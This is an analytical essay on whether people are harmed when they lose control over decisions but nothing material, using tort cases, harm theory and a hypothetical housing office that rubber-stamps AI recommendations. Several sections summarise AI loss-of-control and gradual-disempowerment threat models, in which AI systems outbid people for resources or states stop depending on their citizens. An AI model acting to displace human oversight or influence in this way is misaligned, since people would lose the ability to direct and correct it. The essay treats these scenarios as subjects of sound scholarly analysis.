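# Loss of control as a harm when nothing material is lost

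## What it means to lose control and nothing else

A person or group loses control when they have less actual say over decisions that are theirs to make. This often comes with other losses. For example, a patient whose surgeon ignores their refusal may also be injured. But sometimes the only change is in who makes the decision. The person keeps their money, health and property, and the decision turns out as well as it would have if they had made it. Courts, welfare economists and political philosophers disagree about whether that person has been harmed. Their disagreement now bears on a newer worry, that people are slowly handing decisions to AI systems that make them well enough that nobody can point to any other loss.

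Writing on AI safety usually uses "loss of control" in a different sense. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), defines the risk as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. A clerk who approves whatever the software suggests has not lost control in that sense, since he can switch the program off at any time, but he may still have lost his say in the decisions.

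### Harm, wrong, breach and damage

A harm is a change that leaves someone worse off in some interest. A wrong is a breach of a duty owed to someone, whether or not it leaves them worse off. Legislatures and judges turn some wrongs into breaches of a legal right, so the victim can bring a claim. Compensable damage is narrower still, covering only losses for which a court will award money. The terms are easy to confuse because one act can involve all four, as when a driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg.

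In *Harm Principles*, Edwards describes a case in which A enters B's home without permission, sleeps in B's bed and leaves. Nobody ever finds out, and the visit has no discernible effects. A has wronged B, but whether A has harmed B depends on the theory of harm. The philosopher Joel Feinberg counted setbacks to a person's interests as harms, and on his account a trespass can harm an owner who never notices it. Joseph Raz and others hold that a harm has to diminish someone's prospects in life, by taking away opportunities or the ability to use them, and B's prospects are unchanged. Arthur Ripstein, to whom Edwards credits the example, thinks the nap harms nobody on any plausible view. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, he argues that liberals should give up John Stuart Mill's rule that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and start instead from each person's sovereignty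 over their own affairs.

Judges have had less trouble with trespass. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man entered someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and surveyed part of it as his own, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass, but the appeal court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that injury to the land affects only the amount of damages. American law lets the owner recover even when the intrusion was "beneficial", according to *The Uninjured Plaintiff* (2020). When there is no loss to compensate, a court can award nominal damages, a token sum intended "to recognize the existence of a wrong", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*.

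A landowner can sue over an unauthorised survey that does no damage, but a patient cannot sue in negligence when a surgeon fails to disclose a risk that never materialises. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Jerry Canterbury sued his surgeon partly for failing to disclose a risk of serious disability. Looking back on that case in *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978), the same court put the risk at one percent of such operations and based the duty to disclose on the patient's right to decide what happens to their own body. Of every hundred patients left equally uninformed, then, about ninety-nine would go home without the injury and with no claim in negligence, though they had lost the same choice as the hundredth. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, explain that the tort requires proof of actual damage and that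 exposure to a risk, however unreasonable, is not enough (they think the rule is mistaken). The landowner and the patient are treated differently because trespass protects an owner's right to keep people out while negligence protects people against damage, not because of the size of their losses.

Harm can also occur without a breach. The common law of torts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives people no general protection for their interest in adequate resources, in help when they urgently need it, or in the continued availability of people and things they rely on, so someone can be badly off in all of these ways and have nobody to sue.

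### An invented housing office

In a hypothetical case, a city housing office decides 10,000 applications a year. It buys an AI program that reads each file and recommends granting or refusing the application, and an officer signs off on every decision. The officers reject 800 recommendations in the first year, but by the end of the third year they reject none. Wrong decisions fall from 500 a year to 480, and the average applicant is no worse off.

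That average doesn't show which families gained or lost. The 480 need not all come from the original 500. Some families the officers would have housed now go without, and others get homes they would have missed. Anyone the office wrongly refuses has lost a home, and calling that a loss requires no special theory. The difficult cases are the 9,520 people whose applications were decided correctly, because if they have lost anything, it is only control.

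The officers still formally make the decisions, but in practice none of them does. This makes them the obvious losers, though the decisions were theirs only in the way a trustee's are. They held the authority on the city's behalf, were paid to use it, and could hardly call it theft if the council moved it to another department.

Applicants never made the decision themselves, but they could explain their circumstances to someone with the power to say yes when the file suggested no. They lost that chance when the officers stopped departing from the screen's recommendation. It is debatable whether a chance to persuade amounts to a "say" in a decision. Citizens were less directly involved, since they elected the council that wrote the housing rules and officers applied those rules on their behalf. Any loss to them is small and spread across a whole city, where most people never apply for housing.

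Much also depends on the baseline against which a loss is measured. Edwards separates three baselines with an example. Doctor A maliciously gives a feverish patient a drug that prolongs the fever, but if A had not done so, Doctor B would have poisoned the patient. The patient is no worse off than the moment before, and may even be better off than they would otherwise have been. A has plainly done harm only if the baseline is what the patient was entitled to.

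The answer in the housing case also depends on the comparison. Applicants do slightly better than in the first year, but they may do worse than if officers had kept checking the recommender's work, because a careful officer might have caught some of the 480 errors. And if applicants are entitled to have a person consider their case, all 10,000 are worse off than they should be, however accurate the results. That last answer may come too easily. As Edwards points out, anyone who measures harm from entitlements and thinks a violated right makes a person worse off has to call every violation a harm. On that view, the nap and the broken leg differ only in degree.

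### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long discussions of losing control seldom define control. Their own definition is the ability to choose goals that are within reach but would not happen anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. They call this setting and getting goals for short. They distinguish the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or a whole research community, from the system it uses to reach that goal.

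An entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and reset them later. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system also needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must align well enough with the goals of the whole. Control in this sense always belongs to a particular party at a particular level, and one party can lose it without another gaining it. For example, judges lose some control when AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, even though no AI gains any.

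On this definition, the city seems to have gained control and its officers seem to have lost it. The city wants to house people by need with few mistakes, and it now does so slightly more often. The officers' case is different because Chin and colleagues exclude goals that would come about without anyone acting. Humanity does not control the sunrise, for example, even though it wants the sun to rise. An officer who wants correct decisions, and who would get the same ones if she never opened a file, is in much the same position.

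Half of the definition concerns getting results, so anyone whose results improve counts, other things equal, as more in control. This makes the definition poorly suited to identifying what people lose when their results hold up. The other half is more useful, especially the requirement that people can re-set their goals.

### Delegating and ceding

Suppose that in the fourth year the council decides that families in temporary shelters should come first. If the officers can tell whether the recommendations follow the new rule, and can reject those that do not, the city has only delegated the decisions and can still take them back. If nobody left in the office can tell, the city has ceded them. The change is gradual: the officers keep their legal authority and the reject button, but lose the practice and knowledge they need to use them. The override rate, the share of recommendations that the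 officers reject, is not enough to distinguish delegating from ceding, because officers who check every file and agree also reject nothing. But with 480 errors a year still getting through, the officers seem to have stopped checking.

Barrett and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for something close to ceding, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight for various reasons. One reason, which they take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is that organisations let their controls decay because nothing has gone wrong yet. A slowly falling error count is the kind of record that would have this effect.

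Individuals can do the same in private. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, describes users who asked for romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, sent them with little or no change, and immediately returned for the next instruction. No one took away their say, but whether they gave it up depends on whether they could still have written the messages themselves, which a reader cannot tell from a transcript.

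### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the pattern in the housing office could occur across a whole society without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it. In their view, institutions have served people largely because institutions could not run without them. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, and nothing in their nature guarantees it.
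2. People keep them that way by two routes. One is explicit, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit: firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks.
3. As AI takes over the work, both routes weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
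5. The drift spreads, because money buys policy and policy makes money.
6. If enough institutions drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. For the state, they cite Charles Tilly's argument that rulers became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and military service. They add that officials apply the law with discretion and that soldiers can refuse orders. Their best evidence is probably the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue, because there governments depended less on taxpayers and became more independent of their citizens. This is only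 a partial test, since rentier states still employ human police, judges and clerks, and no state has ever managed without them. Kulveit and colleagues concede this when they write that the implicit route is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen its absence.

Several parts of the argument predict material loss. The fourth step implies it, and the sixth step states it explicitly, as do the scenarios labelled "absolute disempowerment". In those scenarios, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, or a state that no longer needs its population begins to treat it as a threat. These are forecasts that data on food prices or arrests could eventually support or refute.

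The term "relative disempowerment" describes a different case, in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, through owning capital or receiving a basic income, while their share of influence shrinks. Public services improve, crime falls and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. This is the housing office example at the scale of a country. Any objection to losing control that would still hold if prosperity were permanent has to be based on this kind of case.

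*Gradual Disempowerment* does not argue at any length that losing control is bad apart from its results. Much of its case against relative disempowerment concerns what could follow, such as a government that can easily roll back civil liberties. It allows that the cultural version is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Its clearest statement of a remaining loss concerns the economy: even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. The paper calls this an enormous loss of human potential, but that is partly an objection to good things never happening, which is again about results. Philosophers who object to domination, the condition of being subject to a power that can interfere at will, would supply an argument that losing control is bad whatever the results.

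### Hazard or harm

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from losses. In the glossary that Barrett and colleagues use, a hazard is a state of a system that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. A loss is something people want to avoid, such as death, damaged property or a leak of sensitive information. They report that writers on AI more commonly treat loss of control as a hazard, and they credit Francesca Gomez (2025) with the alternative, which lists it as a harm alongside financial loss and loss of life.

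Gomez's version, as reported, concerns control over an AI, and the harm is psychological. It does not apply to the housing office, where applicants may not know that the officers have stopped deciding and so may feel no distress about it. If the distress were the harm, anyone who told them the truth would trigger the harm.

A software update might make the recommender misread disability claims, and officers three years out of practice might approve its mistakes. Anyone who objects to the office for this reason is objecting to a risk, and should give some estimate of how likely it is and how many families it would affect. The objection can justify a rule without settling whether anyone is harmed in a particular case. Edwards similarly argues about the nap that a state concerned only with preventing harm may still forbid every trespass, even harmless ones, because an exemption would encourage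 intruders who end up doing damage. A city could ban rubber-stamping on the same grounds without asking whether this office's applicants had lost anything.

If the bad update and every failure like it were permanently ruled out, someone who still objected could no longer appeal to risk. To call the change a harm, they would have to name an interest of the 9,520 applicants that was set back even though everything that can be counted stayed the same or improved. Calling it a wrong would require them to say what the city owed those applicants besides the correct answer.

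## The view that there is no harm without a further loss

Sceptics hold that people have no interest in control apart from the results it brings. They argue that people want control over decisions because it usually gets them better results, so someone who loses control but keeps the results has lost only a means they didn't need. Sceptics can still say that the city acted wrongly, or that rubber-stamping is too risky to allow. They deny only that the applicants ended up worse off, and they conclude that nobody owes the applicants compensation.

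### The counterfactual test

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg argued that an act harms someone, in the sense that should concern the criminal law, only if it both sets back their interests and wrongs them. The usual check for a setback is the counterfactual test, which compares how the person's interests fare after the act with how they would have fared without it.

In the housing office, the comparison is between the answers applicants received and those they would have received if officers had kept making the decisions. Even a family wrongly refused a home has lost nothing if an officer would have refused them too. Nearly all of the 9,520 people with correct decisions would have had the same answer from an officer, or a worse one. The exceptions are ineligible applicants whom a tired officer would have housed by mistake. They are worse off, but applying the rules correctly did not wrong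 them, so they do not meet Feinberg's other condition.

Control can still matter under this test, because the test compares how a person's interests fare and its result depends on which interests count. Feinberg's list of basic interests includes some freedom from interference and coercion, alongside health, a minimum income and emotional stability. If having a say belongs on that list, losing it is a setback. The sceptic therefore also has to assume that the list contains only goods that someone could count without knowing who made the decision.

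An example from voting supports the view that losing control is not a harm without some further loss. When Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, each existing voter's share of influence over elections shrank, and hardly anyone would call that a harm to them. A defender of control can reply that those voters were never entitled to the larger share. But if entitlement makes the difference, the complaint is that someone has been wronged, and the sceptic denies only that they have been harmed. The sceptic can also explain why losing control feels like a harm, since in ordinary life it almost always comes with some other loss or the risk of one.

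The premise makes some wrongs harder to explain. Suppose a man secretly intercepts his adult sister's post for ten years and answers every job offer and invitation in her name, always as she would have done. On the sceptic's account, she has lost nothing. The sceptic may call the brother's conduct outrageous, but must explain why without pointing to any effect on her.

### An unwanted operation

The English Court of Appeal took a similar view of lost choice in *Shaw v Kovac* (2017). William Ewan died in 2007, aged 86, after an operation to insert a heart valve by a relatively new method. The hospital trust admitted that nobody had properly explained the risks to him and that he would have refused the operation if they had. NHS Resolution, which contested the claim, reports in its *Case of note* that the High Court awarded his estate £15,592, including £5,500 for pain and suffering. The estate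 appealed, seeking another £50,000 for the invasion of his autonomy.

Lord Justice Davis questioned what the extra money would be for, reasoning that a patient's right to choose is already why doctors have a duty to explain risks, and that ordinary damages compensate for breach of that duty. If a patient suffers more from knowing that a doctor ignored their right to choose, a court can increase the ordinary award. He also reasoned that if lost autonomy were a separate loss, even a patient whose operation went perfectly could claim for it. Deka Chambers' *Can a failure to obtain informed consent to medical treatment* (2017) quotes him as finding it "impossible, in my opinion, to see the justification" for that. He also refused a fixed conventional sum like the £15,000 that the House of Lords awarded in *Rees*, a case about a failed sterilisation. The court also refused nominal damages, according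 to Weightmans' *No damages for 'loss of personal autonomy'*.

Ewan's case is an awkward test of whether lost control is a harm by itself, because he also lost his life. The award was small partly because a 1982 statute bars damages for lost expectation of life, and Deka Chambers point out that the extra £50,000 would in effect have bypassed that bar. Only the judge's remark about the successful operation concerns lost choice alone, and he was not deciding such a patient's case.

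### A secret detention policy

A case about two men whom the British government locked up for years comes closer, because the government's wrongdoing changed only how it reached the decision to detain them. In April 2006 it emerged that 1,013 foreign prisoners had left prison without anyone considering whether to deport them. The government's published policy presumed that people awaiting deportation should go free unless there was good reason to hold them. After the scandal, the Home Secretary secretly replaced that policy with a near-total ban on release. Officials released 15 people between December 2006 and July 2008.

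Walumba Lumba, who had served a sentence for wounding, and Kadian Mighty, who had served one for a drugs offence, were both in detention under the secret policy. In the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), a majority held that the government had falsely imprisoned them. As with trespass to land, a claimant does not have to prove any loss. But the court awarded each man £1, because officials applying a lawful policy would inevitably have detained them anyway. (Lumba's detention lasted almost 56 months, and the court sent back a separate question about whether that was too long.)

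Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, addressed an earlier case with the opposite result. Cheshire police had held a man named Roberts from 5.25 to 7.45 one morning without the review that the law required. A review would have approved his detention, but he still received £500. Lord Justice Clarke had reasoned that the wrong was the detention, and that without it Roberts would have been free for those hours. Lord Dyson replied that without the wrong the police would have carried out the review and kept Roberts in custody. He wrote that a prisoner has suffered a real loss if a review would have freed him, but not otherwise.

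Both judges used the counterfactual test, but Clarke imagined the morning without the detention, while Dyson imagined it with the detention made lawful. That difference changed the award by £499. Dyson's version seems better suited to compensation because it isolates what the breach changed. But it also assumes that a proper decision is worth no more than its result, so someone who loses only a proper decision will always get a token sum.

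Three of the nine justices thought the men had no claim at all, and three others would have awarded more than nominal damages, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary. The remaining three supported the £1 award. Lord Dyson also refused "vindicatory" damages, an extra sum to mark the importance of a right. He called them an "unruly horse" and thought a declaration that the detention was unlawful, with nominal damages, was enough.

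A later case, *Hemmati* (2019), limits the hypotheticals a government can rely on. Five asylum seekers sued over their detention under an unlawful policy. The government argued that, had it known its policy was unlawful, it would have adopted a lawful one and detained them anyway. All the justices rejected this argument. Weightmans' *Detention damages* explains that damages are nominal only if officials could have detained the person lawfully under the law and policy that existed at the time.

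By the same logic, a city that had unlawfully let its officers stop reading files could argue that an officer who read them would have reached the same answer, but not that it might have passed a rule letting the software decide. The applicants would probably not get even £1, however, because nobody has trespassed against them and negligence requires damage.

### Reports sent and reports kept on file

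The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court takes this to mean that a claimant must have standing, which requires a "concrete" injury. So a company can violate a right that Congress created without anyone having standing to sue over it in federal court.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a website that sells profiles of individuals because his profile wrongly described him as married, well off and holding a graduate degree. He relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that report on consumers to follow procedures for accuracy. The Supreme Court held that a "bare procedural violation" was not enough to sue. It gave the examples of a company that skips a required notice when all its information is true and a company that publishes an incorrect zip code. The justices found it difficult to imagine how the zip code could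 hurt anyone, in a passage that JD Supra's *Supreme Court Rules in Spokeo* reproduces. They sent the case back to the appeal court, which later let Robins continue.

Five years later the court applied this rule to a much more alarming error. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold lenders an alert for customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The company compared only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez learned about his alert after failing to get a car loan, according to Law and the Workplace's *Supreme Court Concrete Injury Required for Standing in Federal Court* (2021). He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, and an appeal court reduced the award to about $40 million.

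In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court divided the class by whether TransUnion had sent misleading reports about them to other businesses. It had done so for 1,853 people, and the court let them sue, comparing their injury to defamation, where the harm comes from telling a third party. TransUnion kept the same alert in its files on the other 6,332 but sent it to no potential creditor during the period the case covered. The court held that they had no standing to sue over TransUnion's failure to take reasonable care with accuracy. In a passage quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Rules Injury at Law Insufficiently Concrete*, the court reasoned that an insulting letter harms nobody if it is never sent. It also rejected the argument that the 6,332 had faced a risk of harm serious enough to justify damages.

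Another claim in the case is closer to loss of control. When people asked for their files, TransUnion sent the file and a summary of their legal rights in one mailing, and disclosed the terrorist alert in another. All 8,185 class members claimed this was illegal. Someone who does not know about an alert, or how to dispute it, has little say over what lenders read about them. The court let only Ramirez pursue the claim. It noted the lack of evidence that the others would have tried to correct their files if TransUnion had sent everything in the proper form, which is the counterfactual test again.

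The vote was five to four. Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021) calls the line-up unusual because the conservative Justice Thomas wrote the dissent and the three liberal justices joined it. Thomas argued that courts had traditionally heard claims for breach of a duty owed to a particular person without requiring any further injury.

Under the majority's rule, an injury without financial or physical loss can still count as concrete if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Trespass is a long-recognised injury, so the owner of the unfenced land in *Dougherty v. Stepp* would presumably have standing today, while a person wrongly labelled a possible terrorist in a credit agency's files does not. It is hard to believe that the landowner lost more. The rule favours losses with a legal history, which a new way of losing control will usually lack.

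### Four reasons for refusing compensation

Donal Nolan, an Oxford professor of private law, agrees with the English courts but rejects the argument that a claimant must be worse off. Critics of autonomy claims point out that losing a choice can benefit people, as when a gambling website bars an addict. Nolan (2022), in *Negligence and Autonomy*, answers that if the lost choice is itself the damage, a benefit of another kind is irrelevant. Someone who breaks your leg is still liable even if you made profitable investments while recovering. He also thinks that the law's concept of damage does not mean being worse off. His case against compensating lost autonomy as such therefore depends on practical and legal reasons, which could all be sound even if lost control were a harm.

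Nolan treats the vagueness of autonomy as the decisive reason. Some philosophers think autonomy is part of a person's well-being, and others think it is a feature of certain actions or of the will. They also disagree about whether it protects any choice or only valuable ones, and whether it concerns what people want now, what their own long-term values favour, or what they ought to want. Nolan says lawyers argue about the edges of "property" but agree about its core, while even the core of autonomy is in dispute.

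This objection is strong against a general right to autonomy but weaker against a claim about a specific decision. Whether the officers still decide applications is a fairly precise question. But the claim becomes vague again when an applicant says that part of the decision was theirs, because they would have to specify which part.

Double counting is a good reason not to award separate damages for lost autonomy in cases like Ewan's. A person who loses a leg also loses careers and hobbies, and damages for the injury already cover some of that. Compensating lost autonomy as well would mean either charging the defendant twice or separating the lost autonomy from the rest of the loss. But this problem doesn't arise when nothing else has been lost. Nolan accepts that courts could limit compensation for lost autonomy to cases where no other claim exists, but raises another difficulty. English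 law deliberately restricts negligence claims for purely financial loss and for psychiatric illness, and claimants could get round those restrictions by describing their loss as one of autonomy. He allows that critics may have overstated this danger, and that courts could limit it by restricting who owes a duty to whom.

Lord Justice Davis was more worried about too many claims. He asked whether an award to Ewan's estate would lead to awards for assault, for most other torts, and for every medical conversation in which a doctor left something out. NHS Resolution acknowledges that it fought the case partly to protect scarce NHS money. In the housing office, giving £15,000 to each of the 9,520 applicants with correct decisions would cost the city £142.8 million, for a year in which its decisions improved. That is a strong argument against paying £15,000, but it does not show that the applicants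 lost nothing. A harm to many people is still a harm, and a court could award less or order the city to change its practice.

Nolan calls the usual "floodgates" argument largely spurious. He worries instead about the freedom of the people who might have to pay. For example, turning down a job applicant can greatly narrow the applicant's choices, and an employer could hardly know in advance which refusals would lead to liability.

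The lack of a measure is the most serious of the four. Pain has no market price either, and the High Court still awarded £5,500 for it, but everyone agrees that worse pain deserves more money. There is no such agreement about what makes one loss of control worse than another, so a judge has no basis for calculating an award. Nolan asks whether the award should shrink if the operation succeeds, if the patient never finds out, or if the patient would have agreed anyway. Davis thought there should be no award if the patient would have agreed anyway. The philosopher Roger Crisp thinks this has no bearing on whether the doctor violated the patient's autonomy, and Nolan thinks the violation remains but is less serious. A fixed sum would avoid the calculation, but Nolan thinks it would be unfair to treat a forgotten detail and a deliberate deception alike.

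Nolan would allow negligence claims for some specific losses of autonomy. His main example is reproductive choice, where a clinic's carelessness leaves someone with a child they had decided not to have, or destroys their only chance of having one. The loss is easy to identify, few people could cause it, and the cases are similar enough to make a standard sum more suitable. He also sees merit in a claim by observant Sikh guests whose caterer unknowingly served them food containing eggs, which their religion forbids, even though they lose no money and most don't become ill.

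The example of the wedding guests is a problem for the view that only material losses count, but it gives less support to the claim that the housing applicants were harmed. This is because in each of Nolan's examples someone ends up with a result they had chosen to avoid, whereas most of the 9,520 applicants got the answer an officer would have given them.

### The same view in AI law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they do more than reduce people's control over their decisions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to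 someone.

Suppose a shopping assistant invents a shortage to steer people from one kettle to another that is just as good and costs the same. It has deceived them and changed their decision, but it has probably not broken this article, though consumer law may still forbid what it did. If impairing someone's choice were already a significant harm, the article's separate condition of significant harm would add nothing. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests in particular, though its wording leaves room for others. The condition may show only that legislators wanted to reserve a complete ban, with very large fines, for the worst cases.

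English lawyers reach a similar result without a special statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs and the Ministry of Justice supports, published a legal statement on harm from AI on 7 July 2026, as Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports. The statement is not binding, but courts have cited the taskforce's earlier ones. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes and negligence to govern most of the rest. A claimant in negligence must show a duty of care, a breach, and a foreseeable loss caused by the breach, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

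The taskforce's consultation draft concentrated on physical and economic harm. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that claimants who have lost only money usually need a special relationship with the defendant, in which the defendant took on responsibility towards them. Someone who has lost only a say in a decision therefore has little chance of a successful claim. The final statement leaves out data protection and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so it does not directly cover the housing office, though it would cover a private firm that did the same thing.

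Such a firm would probably be careless in law. The taskforce thinks professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent, and it suggests courts could draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records showing what went wrong. A client who lost money because nobody checked the output might therefore win even if the firm could not reconstruct how the software reached its answer. But if the unchecked answer was right, the client could prove duty and breach and still have no claim in negligence.

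## The view that a lost choice is itself damage: medical cases

Some courts have awarded people damages for losing a choice, mostly in cases about surgery or having children. In those cases nobody disputes whose decision it was. But the claimants usually lost something else as well, so it takes some work to tell how much of the money, if any, was for the lost choice.

### A fixed sum for an unplanned child

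Karina Rees has a genetic condition that has left her blind in one eye since the age of two, with limited sight in the other. She felt unable to carry out the ordinary duties of a mother and asked to be sterilised. The surgeon did the operation carelessly, and she later gave birth to a healthy son. She would not have had a child if the surgeon had operated competently, so the mistake changed how her life went as well as taking the decision away from her.

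In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), Rees sued for the cost of raising her son. Four years earlier, in *McFarlane*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had refused to award that cost to the parents of a healthy child. Lord Bingham's reading of that decision was that the judges were unwilling to treat a child purely as a financial liability, saw no way to value the rewards of parenthood, and worried about the drain on the NHS. In *Rees*, the House of Lords judges kept the rule, but four of the seven added £15,000 for every parent in this position, on top of damages for the pregnancy and birth.

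Lord Bingham wrote that such a parent loses the opportunity "to live her life in the way that she wished and planned". He called the £15,000 a conventional award, neither calculated nor meant as compensation, but more than a token recognition of the wrong. Only Lord Millett was clearly compensating Rees for lost control. He identified the loss of an aspect of her autonomy, the right to limit the size of her family. Lord Nicholls wanted to recognise a legal wrong with far-reaching effects, and admitted that any figure would be arbitrary. Lord Scott valued the benefit she should have received from a careful operation. As the Singapore Court of Appeal pointed out in *ACB v Thomson Medical Pte Ltd and others* (2017), the four disagreed about what the injury was and whether the money was compensation for it.

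English judges had used fixed sums before, awarding £200 and later £500 for lost expectation of life until 1982. Ewan's estate could no longer claim damages of this kind. Lord Pearce defended the practice because he did not want trials in which "a long face was the only safe passport to a large award". Lord Bingham also thought it undesirable to give parents a reason to portray themselves or their children as disabled. A fixed sum crudely answers Nolan's complaint that nobody can measure lost autonomy, since the judge has to decide whether the loss happened but not how bad it was. But it also gives the same amount for very different losses. Tsachi Keren-Paz, a professor of private law at Keele University, objects that a woman who never wanted to be a mother seems to have lost more than one who felt she had enough children.

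### A warning that would have changed the date

Carole Chester had suffered from back pain for years when she saw the neurosurgeon Fari Afshar on a Friday in November 1994. She asked about the risks of surgery, and he replied that he hadn't crippled anybody yet. He did not mention a 1 to 2 percent risk of serious nerve damage. He operated with proper skill the following Monday, but her nerves were damaged and she woke up partly paralysed.

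The trial judge found that a proper warning would have led her to put off the operation and get a second or third opinion. He could not say whether she would have gone ahead in the end. If she had, the risk would have been the same on any day and with any competent surgeon.

Whether the missing warning caused Chester's injury depends on whether one looks at her alone or at patients generally. Suppose a surgeon operates on 1,000 patients facing the same risk without warning them, and between 10 and 20 suffer nerve damage. If he warns them all and they all come back a month later, 10 to 20 will still suffer it, though probably different ones. Any victim can truthfully say that a delay would almost certainly have saved her, but the warnings don't reduce the number of injuries. In the House of Lords' *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), Lord Hoffmann compared her argument to that of a gambler who says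 that if he had been told the odds on number 7 at roulette, he would have come back next week or gone to a different casino.

He was in the minority. The judges held Afshar liable for the nerve damage by three to two, although the majority accepted that the ordinary rules of causation did not support this. Lord Steyn thought her "right of autonomy and dignity" justified a narrow exception. Lord Hope gave a more practical reason. Under the ordinary rules, a patient who knows she would have refused the operation can say so and win, but one who would have found the decision hard cannot honestly say that and would get nothing, although she most needs the warning.

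The House of Lords set no sum for the lost choice itself. It held that Chester should receive damages for her injury and left the amount to a later hearing. Lord Hoffmann and Lord Bingham dissented. Lord Hoffmann saw a case for a "modest solatium", a small payment for the affront, but thought the amount would be hard to set and lawsuits too expensive for such small sums. Lord Bingham, who had proposed the £15,000 award a year earlier, did not think courts should protect the right to a warning with potentially very large damages when the surgeon's failure to warn had not been shown to make the patient physically worse off.

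The result is odd if the damages are meant to compensate for lost choice, because patients whom the surgeon left equally uninformed get full damages if the risk materialises and nothing if it doesn't, much like the hundredth patient and the other ninety-nine under *Canterbury*.

Later judges have kept the exception narrow. Austin (2021) explains in *Correia, Diamond and the Chester Exception* that the Court of Appeal now requires patients to prove that they would at least have delayed the treatment. In 2018 Lord Justice Leggatt called *Chester* "problematic", partly because negligence law does not traditionally protect the right to make an informed choice. He suggested that the Supreme Court might reconsider the decision.

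A case Austin discusses shows how little of the patient's choice this test may protect. A surgeon repaired Ms Diamond's hernia with mesh without telling her that he could have stitched it instead, or that mesh could complicate a pregnancy. She testified that she would have chosen stitches. The trial judge found her truthful but influenced by hindsight. He reasoned that stitches would probably have failed, so choosing them would have been irrational, and that she was not someone who would act irrationally. She lost that part of her claim. English law allows patients to refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for none, and Austin argues that the exception, as judges now apply it, does not fit with that right.

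### Paying for the choice separately

The Israeli Supreme Court had already distinguished the lost choice from the physical injury. Miassa Ali Daaka entered Carmel Hospital in Haifa in January 1988 for an operation on her left leg. Two days later, when she was sedated on the operating table, staff asked her to sign a consent form for a biopsy of her right shoulder. The biopsy found no cancer, but the shoulder stayed stiff and left her with a 35 percent disability.

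In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Daaka v. Carmel Hospital* (1999), Justice Or, writing for most of the seven judges, found that the doctors had reasonably decided to biopsy the patient's shoulder and had done it properly, but had been negligent in how they obtained her consent. He also found that she would almost certainly have agreed if asked properly, so she could recover nothing for the harm to her shoulder. But he awarded her a separate sum for the violation of her autonomy, which he treated as its own head of damage, or category of loss.

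Two of his colleagues disagreed about what Daaka would have done. Justice Strasberg-Cohen put the chance that Daaka would have refused at 50 percent and would have given her half the damages for her shoulder as well as the award for autonomy. Justice Beinisch thought Daaka would have refused and should recover for the whole injury. Beinisch would have reserved autonomy awards for rare cases and did not think this was one.

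Justice Or came much closer than the English cases to treating lost control as a harm, because he set the physical injury aside before deciding what was left. The case would have tested this idea better if the biopsy had gone well, but patients with good results seldom sue. Under his reasoning, such a patient could also claim, which Lord Justice Davis found impossible to justify in *Shaw*.

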